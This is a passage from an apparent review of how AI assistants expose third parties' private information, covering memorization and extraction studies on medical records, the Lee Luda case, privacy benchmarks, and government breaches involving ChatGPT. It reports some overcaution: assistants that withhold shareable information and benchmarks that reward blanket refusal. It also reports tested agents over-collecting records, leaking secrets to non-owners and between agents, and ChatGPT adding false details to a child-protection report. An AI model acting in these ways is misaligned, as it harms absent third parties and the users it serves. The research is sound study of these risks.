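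The researchers then posed as people who knew different amounts about a patient. Someone who knew only public facts, such as age, marital status and occupation, got little, and adding the name barely helped. The largest increase came with the details on an appointment reminder: name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor's name and location of the practice. Given those five details, the model wrote a note containing at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real records in 95.9% of attempts. On average, the copied text came from nearly three different notes.

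The model could also reveal diagnoses without copying. The researchers scored how well its notes separated patients with a diagnosis from patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the five details, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV among notes that mentioned the condition. The scores were about 0.62 and 0.50 for similar patients whose records had not been in training, so most of the leak came from training on the patients' own records. Notes that attributed an abortion to a patient were right 98% of the time, but the researchers had chosen the test patients so that about half had the diagnosis. The error rate would be higher in an ordinary list of patients.

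Much of the copied text was harmless. About 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases such as "Negative for chest pain", and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

The design was also close to a worst case. Every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the researchers tested the model before it had any training as a chat assistant, though such training might have suppressed copying. Each patient had about 14 notes on average, and the model was trained on the whole collection three times. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so the same sentence may have appeared dozens of times during training.

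The researchers point out that billing staff or members of a patient's household could know the five details. Nadia's partner would know most of them and could find the rest on a letter. If her clinic trained a model this way and he could use it, he would have a better chance than almost any stranger of extracting her records.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. Given the beginning of a record, the models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the US legal category that includes identifying details in medical records. Of 200 outputs the researchers read, 98 contained other potentially sensitive material, such as family relationships. An attacker who has the start of someone's record already knows a good deal, so this threat is narrower than the one from an appointment reminder.

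### A case file pasted once

Suppose Marta pastes the boy's file into a consumer account once. For a sentence from it to reach a stranger, the provider must first be allowed to train on the conversation, which depends on the account and its settings. The provider must then select the conversation, and the sensitive lines must get past its filters. Providers do not publish how many conversations they select or how much their filters miss, so an outsider cannot calculate how likely either step is.

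Next, the model must store the sentence. The Smart Compose test and the failure of membership inference on pre-training data both suggest this is unlikely after one appearance, but researchers have found models that memorized text from a single training example. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* mentions estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. If those rates applied to a file of 70 passages, the model would have about a one in fifteen chance of storing at least one passage at the lower rate, and would store about seven on average at the higher rate. But the estimates cover all training text, including passages that appear many times, so the rate for a file that appears once should be well below the average.

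Marta could make reproduction more likely without noticing. If she starts a new conversation for each monthly report and pastes in the whole file every time, the training data may contain it a dozen times. The neighbour's statement may also appear in the school's letter and the police summary, which are in the same file.

Stored text then has to survive later training. It often does. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of what models memorized in continued pre-training remained after fine-tuning. Finally, someone has to enter a prompt close enough to the original, and the assistant's safeguards have to let the answer through. A stranger with no interest in the boy would have almost no chance of retrieving the text by accident, but a relative who knows the names, dates and social worker would have a better one.

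Even then, the relative might not know whether the model had reproduced the answer or invented it. Models make up plausible details, so someone who asked about the family could get a false allegation that looks like reproduced text. Either kind of answer could harm the parents.

The whole chain is improbable for any one file pasted once, but with millions of users pasting other people's information every day, it is likely to happen to somebody. Neither the user nor the third party would have any way of knowing.

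Outsiders cannot properly test whether a model can reproduce what was pasted into it. A researcher could paste an invented case file containing a random number into a consumer account, wait for the next model and ask for the number. If the model didn't produce it, the provider might have skipped or filtered the conversation, the model might have trained on it without storing the number, or the researcher might have used the wrong prompt. Measuring exposure would distinguish some of these explanations, but it requires the model's probabilities for every candidate number, and a chat window shows only the answer. A fair membership test also needs texts known to be in the training data and comparable texts known to be outside it, which only the provider can supply.

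Providers could run such tests themselves. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 report included canaries and that its Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reports measured the recovery of training passages. Their own study covers openly available models and public or invented data, so it does not show how much the models behind ChatGPT have stored from users' conversations.

### Lee Luda

The best-known case of a chatbot repeating private messages involved a different mechanism. Lee Luda, or Iruda, was a Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student that gained more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release. In January 2021 people complained that it made racist and homophobic remarks, and it also emerged that its answers contained real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers (Kim, 2021, *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*).

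The messages came from people in Ruth's position. The developer, Scatter Lab, also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people submitted excerpts of their conversations on KakaoTalk, Korea's most popular messaging service, for relationship advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users to develop the chatbot, more than 15,000 per user. The company did not remove names, phone numbers or addresses.

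Scatter Lab also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and the chatbot replied by choosing one of them. An answer could therefore contain a bank account number even if the model had memorized nothing, because the system was sending a stored message to a new reader. Deleting the message from the database would have prevented this, and that is much easier than removing a text from a trained model.

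When they logged into the apps, the users had agreed to terms that mentioned "New Service Development". On 28 April 2021 Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission decided that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have foreseen from those words that their messages would be used to build a chatbot. The Korean law firm note *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (Shin & Kim, 2021) adds that the regulator also objected to the reply database, because the company had not disguised the identities of the people in it.

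The commission found eight violations. Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* puts the total penalty at 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time, or roughly 15 cents per user. In one violation, Scatter Lab had published files on the code-sharing site GitHub that included 1,431 messages with first names, partial locations and relationships.

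Every conversation also had another participant, such as the boyfriend or ex-wife the user wanted advice about. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the decision discusses only whether users had consented. Even a perfectly clear consent form would not have informed the other participants.

Users later sued. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that on 12 June 2025 a Seoul court found that the company had not obtained meaningful consent, and rejected its arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that the training was scientific research. The court awarded affected users 100,000 to 400,000 won each (about $73 to $290). Scatter Lab appealed the following month (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

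### Whether memorization gets too much attention

Lee Luda's answers came from a database, and the leaks of stored chats described earlier did not depend on memorization either. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers have concentrated on the wrong danger. They list four other kinds of incident: leaks of conversations, agents that pass on information they can access, models that infer private facts from harmless text, and tools that assemble scattered public facts about a person. They consider these more immediate than extraction and easier to carry out on a large scale.

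They support this with a count of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection of conversations, and less than 8% with the other three kinds of incident. The 92% covers both subjects, and a count of papers measures how much attention a subject gets, which may differ from how much it needs. Memorization is also easier to study than most of the other subjects, because a researcher with an open model can plant a secret and measure the result.

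The argument is largely right about where the danger to Owen is today. A stored conversation contains all forty messages, in order, and anyone who gets into the account can read them. Extracting them from a model would yield a fragment at best. But Mireshghallah and Li also overlook people like him. In their classification, the victim of a leaked conversation is the user, and bystanders appear mainly as people whose information is already public or whom someone tries to profile. The classification has no category for a person whose private information reached the assistant through somebody else's conversation.

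Memorization is still worth studying because it makes deletion hard. Erasing a stored chat does not remove what a trained model has memorized from it. Developers have tried "unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples. The most thorough method is to retrain the model without them, which is very expensive for a large model.

Even removing information from a model may leave traces if older versions remain available. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on invented patient records and then removed some of them. Ordinary prompts to the new model recovered none of the removed records in full. But an attack that also used the old model succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 14% for ordinary prompts before the deletion. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) adds that later training can change which information people can extract from a model,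 so a secret that nobody can extract from one version may be extractable from the next.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different periods. Soon after Ruth's paste, the stored conversation is by far the greater risk to Owen, and she can reduce it by deleting the chat. Years later, the conversation may be gone, and any trace in a model would be the one copy that neither of them could remove. Data protection law determines whether such a trace also gives Owen legal rights over the model. He would have trouble using any such rights, because he would first have to show that the trace exists, and only the provider has the data to test for it.

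## Tests of how assistants treat information about other people

A model can expose Owen without having memorized his messages. When Ruth asks her question, all forty messages are in the prompt, and if she has connected her mailbox, the assistant can fetch more. What it includes in a reply, an email or a calendar entry depends largely on how its developer has trained it to treat people outside the conversation.

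### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI calls its public Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version commits the company to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI" (*Model Spec*, 2025). Read literally, this covers Ruth but not Owen, because only Ruth is interacting with an AI.

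A more specific rule does cover Owen. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists "Protect people's privacy" among the rules in the February 2025 version, and adds that the model may transform sensitive personal data, for example by summarising it. Together, these rules mean ChatGPT should refuse a stranger who asks for Owen's medical history but should help Ruth with the messages she has pasted. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but none that mention privacy.

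Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values for the model to weigh when a request might cause harm. Claude can therefore help Nadia with her partner's messages and refuse him when he pastes hers, but its behaviour is harder to predict. Neither company requires the person described to consent before the assistant helps.

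These documents state intentions. Finding out what the models do takes tests, and most of those tests concern the user's own secrets.

### IDP-Bench

Hussain and colleagues present IDP-Bench as the first benchmark, or standard test, for information that concerns several people at once. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite an older collection of invented information flows so that each involved joint data, such as a group photo, a contact list or a shared calendar entry. After automatic checks, 97 scenarios remained. Each has a main subject and one to five other people, most often two or three, whose information would be shared along with the main subject's.

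The model under test reads a six-sentence story and a vague instruction that gives a message's purpose but not what to include. It then answers nine questions, each worded five ways. Seven ask it to identify the parts of the information flow, including the sender, the recipient, the other people affected and what the message would reveal about them. The eighth asks whether the data belongs to more than one person, and the ninth whether sharing it would be appropriate. Two of the models under test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, also grade all the answers, including their own.

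Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models, which anyone can download. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but the models were much worse at working out who those people were. Llama 3.1 70B did best, listing the other people correctly about 80% of the time, while the remaining seven models did so between 54% and 74% of the time. Many of the wrong answers were partly right. The largest Qwen model was fully correct in a little over 60% of its answers and partly correct in about another third, so when it was wrong, it had usually found some of the people affected but missed others or added people who did not belong. In Ruth's thread, such a model might notice Owen and overlook his wife.

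Scenarios with more people in them were no harder than the rest, which suggests that the number of people alone did not cause the models' errors. On the final question, the two largest Qwen models judged the sharing inappropriate more than 90% of the time. The smaller Qwen models mostly did so between 60% and 71% of the time, and the Llama models about 75%.

The scores on the last two questions deserve little confidence. A model that always answers yes gets full marks on the eighth, because the data always belongs to several people, and a model that always refuses gets full marks on the ninth. The researchers also ran a small check on 17 scenarios written by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On these, the smallest Qwen model never recognised shared data and always judged the sharing inappropriate. It would have got the same scores by answering no to both questions without reading the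 scenarios.

After reviewers raised the issue, Hussain and colleagues checked whether models judged appropriateness better when they had correctly named the people affected, as they should if the judgement depended on seeing who those people were. The models hardly did better: by one grader's marks, they were right about appropriateness 76.9% of the time overall and 77.3% of the time when they had listed everyone correctly in all five wordings. The figure rose to about 83% when they had also been consistently right about what the message would reveal. The researchers conclude that judging appropriateness is a separate skill, perhaps drawing on a general awareness of privacy norms, but a habit of refusing would explain the result equally well.

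Testing whether a model rejects all sharing would take scenarios in which sharing is right, such as a woman showing a refuge her partner's threats, or someone telling a boy's foster carer about his allergies. A model that approved these and rejected those in which sharing is wrong would have shown some judgement.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about the assistants most people use, because the models tested come from two families released in 2024, well behind current ones. Hussain and colleagues excluded specialised professional settings, so the benchmark has no child-protection files or lists of aid applicants. None of its questions covers whether the sender should have shown the data to the model.

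### Knowing a norm and following it

All nine questions in IDP-Bench ask a model for an opinion, and a model's opinions poorly predict what it does. The clearest early evidence of this came from PrivacyLens, the 2024 collection that IDP-Bench builds on and from which Guo's group took its scenarios about Emily. PrivacyLens uses the five parameters of contextual integrity to describe 493 information flows that break a norm. It expands each description into a story, and then into a task for an agent with tools such as email and a calendar.

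A model might agree that an employee's job search is none of their manager's business, but *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same kind of model can tell the manager about a job-search meeting when it writes an email using material it has fetched. Hussain and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B leaked sensitive information in more than a quarter of the agent tasks, and that models' answers to direct questions did not reliably predict which model would leak. One likely reason is that a request to draft an update focuses the model on the update instead of on whether sharing the information is appropriate.

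Those models are now old, and researchers have since begun testing the parts of an agent's work that nobody reads. AgentLeak, a 2026 test of systems in which several agents cooperate, found personal data in 27.2% of the messages meant for people and 68.8% of the messages between agents. The same research group investigated the reason for this difference in *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). They gave four models invented records of patients, banking clients, witnesses and employees, with a policy on handling them, and varied one sentence saying who would receive the reply. Like the boy in Marta's file, the people in these records are third parties.

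The plain-text replies revealed something they should not have in 83% of cases when the recipient was a person using a secure portal, and in 95% when it was an automated agent. The difference was largest for health records, where the rate rose from 59% to 83%. The rate was high even with human recipients mostly because the researchers chose pushy and devious requests. With ordinary requests, it was 12%.

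The paper's numbers are better supported than the explanation in its title. In a follow-up, GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 fields of a record to an ordinary person, 5.0 to an agent and 4.8 to a human software engineer. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so the model may have been less careful in any setting that looked technical. A similar follow-up on Llama 3.3 found no reliable effect, and the gap between people and agents almost vanished when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. Their practical point still applies to a hospital or agency that links several agents, because a check on the letter that reaches the patient would miss any information the agents had passed to each other.

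### What an agent can piece together

When Ruth pastes messages into an assistant, she knows which ones she has supplied, but once she connects her mailbox and calendar, the assistant decides what to read. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) explain in *Agents That Know Too Much* why this makes privacy harder to protect. A chatbot's developer could filter the final answer, but an agent can also expose information through the searches it runs, the records it retrieves, the text it passes to other programs and the notes it writes to memory.

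Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that most research on leaks from agents has been about attackers who trick them. Ordinary requests can cause leaks too. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, studied the first stage, when an agent decides what to fetch. In their opening example, an agent that needs one vital sign from a patient's record also retrieves the patient's national ID number and home address.

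The researchers wrote 1,182 such cases with invented records, covering health care, government, legal services and other fields. For each one, they worked out the least information that would complete the task and made sure a narrow request would return it. Agents built on ten different models fetched sensitive information beyond that minimum in 7% to 52% of cases. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest at the tasks, fetched the least, and Claude Sonnet 4, the best at them, fetched the most.

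Models that completed more tasks generally over-collected more, but GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed 85.7% of the tasks, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 (86.5%), and over-collected in only 21% of cases, so completing the tasks evidently did not require so much over-collection. Zhang and colleagues count what an agent reads, whether or not it shares the information, and a caseworker might consider some of the extra reading harmless. It matters more when the model runs on its provider's computers, because each additional field about a patient goes there too.

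An assistant can infer private facts about someone by combining details from several sources. Suppose Ruth's calendar shows that she drove Owen to a clinic on three Tuesdays, an email from a mutual friend mentions that he is sleeping in the spare room, and a shared receipt lists a pharmacy. The assistant could infer that Owen is ill and that his marriage is in trouble, though nobody told it either. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests for this kind of inference, and El Yagoubi and colleagues report that its leak rate exceeded 90% across eight models. The paper attributes the leaks to agents giving more weight to the reward for being helpful than to the penalty for intruding on someone's privacy.

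The research closest to Owen's situation concerns personal archives. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on this subject, describes a 2026 study of agents with access to a person's messages, emails, calendar and documents. The agents could combine details from these sources to infer sensitive information about other people in that person's life. The harm falls on those people, whose secrets can be revealed through access that the user granted.

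The request may also come from someone other than the user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an agent managed its owner's mailbox, which the researchers had filled with invented emails. When a person who was not the owner asked what the emails were about, the agent, trying to give context, passed on sensitive details unredacted. One email in the mailbox contained a secret about a third person, Natalie. She would have been relying on her correspondent to keep it private, and on the software reading the correspondent's mail not to disclose it.

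CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, gave models the stored memories of ten invented users, each with more than a hundred personal attributes, and tasks for which only some of those attributes were appropriate to share. Hussain and colleagues report that inappropriate disclosure reached 69%, and that it grew as the models performed more tasks and received the same prompts repeatedly. An assistant that had stored a detail about Owen could misuse it each time Ruth asked for something.

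Benchmarks such as CIMemories check for secrets stated in the text. Huang and colleagues measured what a recipient could work out from a message that never states the secret. They gave five 2026 models the memories of ten invented people. Each person's memories held everyday facts, plus three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The model then answered a routine message about a hotel, a journey or a meal. A separate model, which saw only the reply, tried to guess the sender's sensitive attribute.

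In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a man with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the travel coordinator can still guess it from these requests. The table gives the share of cases in which a reply named the attribute outright and the share in which the separate model's first guess was right. In each pair of figures, the first is for ordinary instructions and the second is for the same instructions with an added instruction not to overshare.

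| Model | Reply named the attribute | First guess was right | Reply met the task's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3%, then 0% | 35.8%, then 21.0% | 95.1%, then 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1%, then 0.9% | 23.5%, then 14.6% | 90.9%, then 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7%, then 0% | 16.6%, then 13.0% | 92.0%, then 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0%, then 2.9% | 53.7%, then 23.9% | 97.5%, then 96.2% |
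| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2%, then 14.7% | 59.7%, then 33.4% | 97.1%, then 94.8% |

The researchers subtracted the guesses that were right even when the memory held no sensitive records, so the middle column mostly excludes lucky guesses. But the test is harsh. The researchers told the guessing model to look for secrets and counted a case as a leak if any one of five replies revealed the attribute, so a hotel clerk reading a single email would learn less.

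In every case, the secret belonged to the user. The same mechanism should also reveal other people's secrets, though the study did not test this. If Ruth's assistant were arranging a weekend away with friends and asked the organiser to give Owen a room of his own and keep alcohol away from him, the organiser might guess a good deal about Owen. Huang and colleagues recommend that an assistant explain such a risk to the user and get approval before sending the message. That works when the secret is the user's own, but here Ruth would be approving a disclosure about Owen.

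### Remedies and what they cost

Telling a model to be discreet is the easiest remedy. In the table, this instruction nearly eliminated outright disclosure in four of the five models, but a reader could still infer a good deal. It reduced usefulness by only 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. However, the usefulness score covers only needs that the memory stated explicitly and the task required, so it does not count the loss to a man with diabetes who would have liked the refrigerator.

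Zhang and colleagues found that defensive instructions in the prompt reduced the excess information agents collected by only a small fraction.

More reasoning also had mixed effects. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 18.1% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.9% at its highest. The share of correct first guesses fell much less, from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the discretion instruction, extra reasoning made no consistent difference. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to avoid naming the attribute, but it left clues to it in the email, the low-sodium meal and the aisle seat.

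Reasoning about the particular flow of information may help more than general reasoning. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a system that does this before an agent acts. It first blocks data that the task should not use. It then simulates what the recipient could deduce from the message and what they already know, which would catch the refrigerator case. Next it checks who would see the result, since a calendar entry or a group thread may reach more people than the user has in mind. Finally, it cuts the message down to what the task needs.

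An assistant is not told who may know each fact, so it has to infer this. Guo's study of the messages about Emily suggests that friends often share no rule to infer. In more formal settings, a rule often exists and somebody can supply it. A child-protection agency, for example, could write down who may learn what about a family, though Ruth and Owen never will. Hussain and colleagues report that on CI-Bench, a set of 44,000 artificial dialogues and emails, models made better privacy decisions when the prompt spelled out the norms of the setting.

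El Yagoubi and colleagues mention PrivacyChecker, a Microsoft method that prompts a model to apply contextual integrity. It reduced leaks but was less effective in changing, multi-step agent settings.

A stricter approach limits what reaches the model. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out memories that the task does not need, because the leaks they found came from those memories. Removing only the name of a condition would not be enough. When they did this and left the surrounding detail in the stored records, GPT-6.1 Sol's replies revealed the attribute about as often with the discretion instruction in place, 20.6% of the time against 21.0%. For example, a tax record that lists insulin and glucose monitors still points to diabetes without using the word. Anyone who redacts a case file before sending it faces the same difficulty.

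Lahjouji and Colaco favour information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as the system combines it with other data. A rule can then stop the system from sending a conclusion drawn from Owen's messages anywhere it could not send the messages themselves. In their survey, it is the only mechanism that covers both facts assembled from several sources and inferences built up across separate sessions, but somebody still has to write the labels and rules. Lahjouji and Colaco also note that no benchmark yet tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy, so the approach has not been fully tested.

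Of the ways assistants can fail, researchers measure excessive caution least well. Chen and colleagues report that assistants sometimes withhold information they could properly share. They also describe a method that makes an assistant more loyal to its user when someone else puts pressure on it, but that also makes it refuse some legitimate requests. Tests usually count such refusals as a loss to the user, but they can also harm the third party. If Marta's assistant leaves the boy's allergy out of a note to his foster carer because health details are sensitive, it protects his privacy but endangers him.

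### Where the research has looked

Chen and colleagues give the fullest review of what researchers have and have not examined. They searched for work published between January 2022 and September 2026 on assistants designed for one user that end up involving other people. They screened 3,470 papers and, after following up citations and running a further search, kept 58. Of these, 38 date from 2026 and 30 are preprints, which may still change.

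The reviewers extracted 118 risk instances from those studies, each a traceable case in which involving another person led to a risk. The studies supported 94 of these with their own tests or interviews and the rest with argument alone. The reviewers also sorted the people involved by role, making 123 assignments because some instances included more than one kind of person. A hundred were for people directly involved, such as family members who share an account or colleagues who receive an assistant's emails. Fifteen were for people whom a microphone or camera picked up, or who were exposed to what the assistant said or did. Only eight were for people who appeared purely as information in someone else's emails, files or messages.

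Owen, the boy and Daniel's four hundred applicants all belong with those eight. The number measures research attention, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of how common or serious a risk is. A single study could contribute several instances, and the reviewers left out papers that did not connect another person's involvement to an identifiable risk. Even so, fewer than 7% of the assignments went to what may be the most common way an assistant involves someone else, since people often ask for help with emails and relationships.

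Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 instances. For another 70 they had only proposed one, and for 16 the reviewers found neither. Some of the responses that were built or tested could help people like Owen indirectly, for instance by keeping one user's data apart from another's or by adjusting what an assistant discloses according to who receives it. Researchers have still only proposed limiting an agent's access according to what it might infer by combining sources, which would directly address the clinic visits and the spare room.

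Most of the tested measures that give affected people some control apply to data from sensors, such as cameras and microphones. One system crops images from headset cameras and asks the user to confirm before uploading them to a cloud model, and others filter out the voices of passers-by. The reviewers describe no tested way for people who appear in someone else's documents to learn that an assistant has read them, or to object. Designing one would be awkward. If Ruth pasted Owen's messages into an assistant, for example, a notice to Owen would also reveal that she had sought advice about him.

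## Reported cases in public services and health care

Owen will probably never find out that an assistant has read his messages. People in an organisation's files have a somewhat better chance of finding out, because many governments require organisations to report serious data breaches. Some of these reports describe events much like Marta's paste and Daniel's upload. Four cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States can be compared, although the evidence for them ranges from a regulator's full investigation to a few short notices.

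### A court report in Victoria

Around September 2023, a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court, which uses such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and can stay at home. The parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against their own child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders. The worker's team manager approved the report before it went to the court.

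About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read the report and suspected that ChatGPT had written parts of it, because the language was unusual and the assessment of risk was weak. The department investigated, replaced the report and told the people affected. In December it told the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) is the most thorough account of any of the four cases.

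The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The worker denied entering personal information and claimed to remove names first. Nobody could check this, because only the user can see the history of a personal ChatGPT account, and the department's logs showed visits to the website but not what anyone typed. The worker's resignation limited further questioning.

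OVIC decided that the worker had probably entered names and other personal details. Names appeared often in the passages that looked machine-written, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all first and put them back afterwards. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names while showing colleagues how to use the tool. The department replied, correctly, that nobody could definitively confirm this, but the regulator only had to decide which account was more likely, and it gave good reasons.

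OVIC treated OpenAI as a recipient of the information rather than as the provider of a tool. It considered the worker's use of ChatGPT an unauthorised disclosure to OpenAI, which put information about the child, the parents and a carer outside the department's control. The parents and the carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned of this. OVIC did not establish what OpenAI did with the information, or whether the account allowed OpenAI to train models on it.

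The inaccuracies could have done more damage. The report recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll as a strength of the family because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". Other passages also played down the danger to the child. These errors favoured the parents and could have harmed the child, whereas the earlier discussion of Marta's report concerned the harm an unchecked draft could do to parents. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision by the department or the court.

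The worker had also used ChatGPT for case notes, letters to clients and two other court reports. The department therefore reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. The signs included American spelling, overly positive descriptions and sentences that made no sense. The reviewers found it hard to tell ChatGPT's mistakes from the unit's own poor work, and they sometimes disagreed. OVIC read nine examples and agreed that none had affected the assessment of risk as badly as the first report, but thought staff had probably entered personal information to produce them.

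One of the examples describes a family's home in the style of a novel, with stained carpets, empty pizza boxes and a musty smell. A reader cannot tell from the text whether the worker saw all of this or ChatGPT added some of the details. If it did, the family's official record contains false evidence of neglect.

When the worker drafted the report, the department had general policies on privacy and technology but no rules for staff about AI tools. It had covered the risks in three sessions in May 2023, but only for managers. In October 2023 it issued guidance that told staff not to enter client information into public tools. OVIC thought the guidance was broadly suitable but not enough for child protection, since the department could not see whether staff followed it.

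In September 2024 the regulator ordered the department to ban child-protection staff from using such tools, block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and keep looking for new ones to block. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026. In OVIC's announcement of the findings, the Information Commissioner, Sean Morrison, accepted that some uses of generative AI may be beneficial but considered the privacy risks too great for information this delicate.

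The order also covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which an organisation can run under its own business account. Such an account would have addressed much of the concern about disclosure, but not the concern about accuracy. The department agreed in its reply that even secure, approved tools pose a significant risk when staff do not check the output properly. OVIC allowed the department to apply for changes if models became better at understanding context. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one would be much less likely to praise the parents for the doll. This weakens the case against approved tools, but does not affect whether a worker may send a child's file to an outside company without permission.

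### Flood victims' records in New South Wales

After severe floods in 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales set up the Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program, which buys flood-prone homes or helps owners raise or rebuild them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor for the state's Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about the program to ChatGPT. According to the Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, with information about 2,031 people. It included names, addresses, dates of birth, some health information and limited comments on people's finances, but no bank details or passport, driver's licence or tax numbers.

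*New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) describes a parliamentary budget hearing at which Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, testified that the contractor had downloaded the file from one of the program's databases and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, against government policy. The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but the authority could not see into a personal account and had to ask the contractor for a copy. The contractor at first supplied the wrong files. Once the authority had the right one, specialists had to work out whose information it contained.

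The minister responsible for the authority formally learned of the breach on 7 July, almost four months after the upload. The public learned of it on 6 October, when Janelle Saffin's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025) announced that the minister had ordered an expert review. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported that this was a public holiday and that the authority's early estimate was up to 3,000 people affected. Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025) reported that by 14 October the authority had settled on 2,031 people and was contacting them. At the hearing, the minister called the delay unsatisfactory.

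The completed review found that the NSW Reconstruction Authority needed stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks on data security, according to a summary on the authority's page. In response, the authority has limited manual downloads from its main systems, expanded staff training and committed to setting up a dedicated privacy team. It also describes controls that block staff from uploading personal information to AI tools. The download limit acts at an earlier step than a block on ChatGPT, because the contractor had to take a file out of the database before uploading it.

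The summary does not explain why the contractor uploaded the spreadsheet, why the minister did not hear about it until July, or what happened to the data. The NSW Reconstruction Authority considers the risk of misuse low. It and the state's cyber security agency have searched the internet and the dark web for the information and found none. Such a search could find records that someone had published or put up for sale, but not a copy in OpenAI's storage or in a collection of training text. In a March 2026 entry in its public register of breaches, the authority listed how long the information had been available as "Ongoing".

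### Eindhoven and the Dutch regulator

The first two cases each began with one worker, whereas in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, an analysis showed that employees had uploaded many files about residents and colleagues to public AI websites, including documents about care and youth welfare. The city reported the breach to the Dutch Data Protection Authority on 23 October 2025, according to *Privacy and LLMs*, a company blog post by Lintermans. In *AI in the Workplace*, an article from the law firm Ploum, Westhoeve (2026) attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience and describes their scope and impact as unclear.

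The regulator already had concerns about Eindhoven. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), a letter to the city's executive, shows that the regulator stepped up its supervision in March 2023 and was still reviewing progress in October 2024. It was monitoring data leaks, among other matters. The city may therefore have had weaker privacy practices than others, or it may have been looking harder for problems. Either would make it more likely to appear in the news than a city with the same habits but no such supervision.

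Rankiteo's *Municipality of Eindhoven*, which summarises news coverage from December 2025, reports that the Dutch regulator had recorded dozens of breaches that year involving workplace use of chatbots. Earlier breaches reported to the regulator involved medical data and a telecom company's file of customers' addresses, according to the Dutch technology site Computable. The regulator observed that staff often used chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules.

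### Patients' records at two American hospitals

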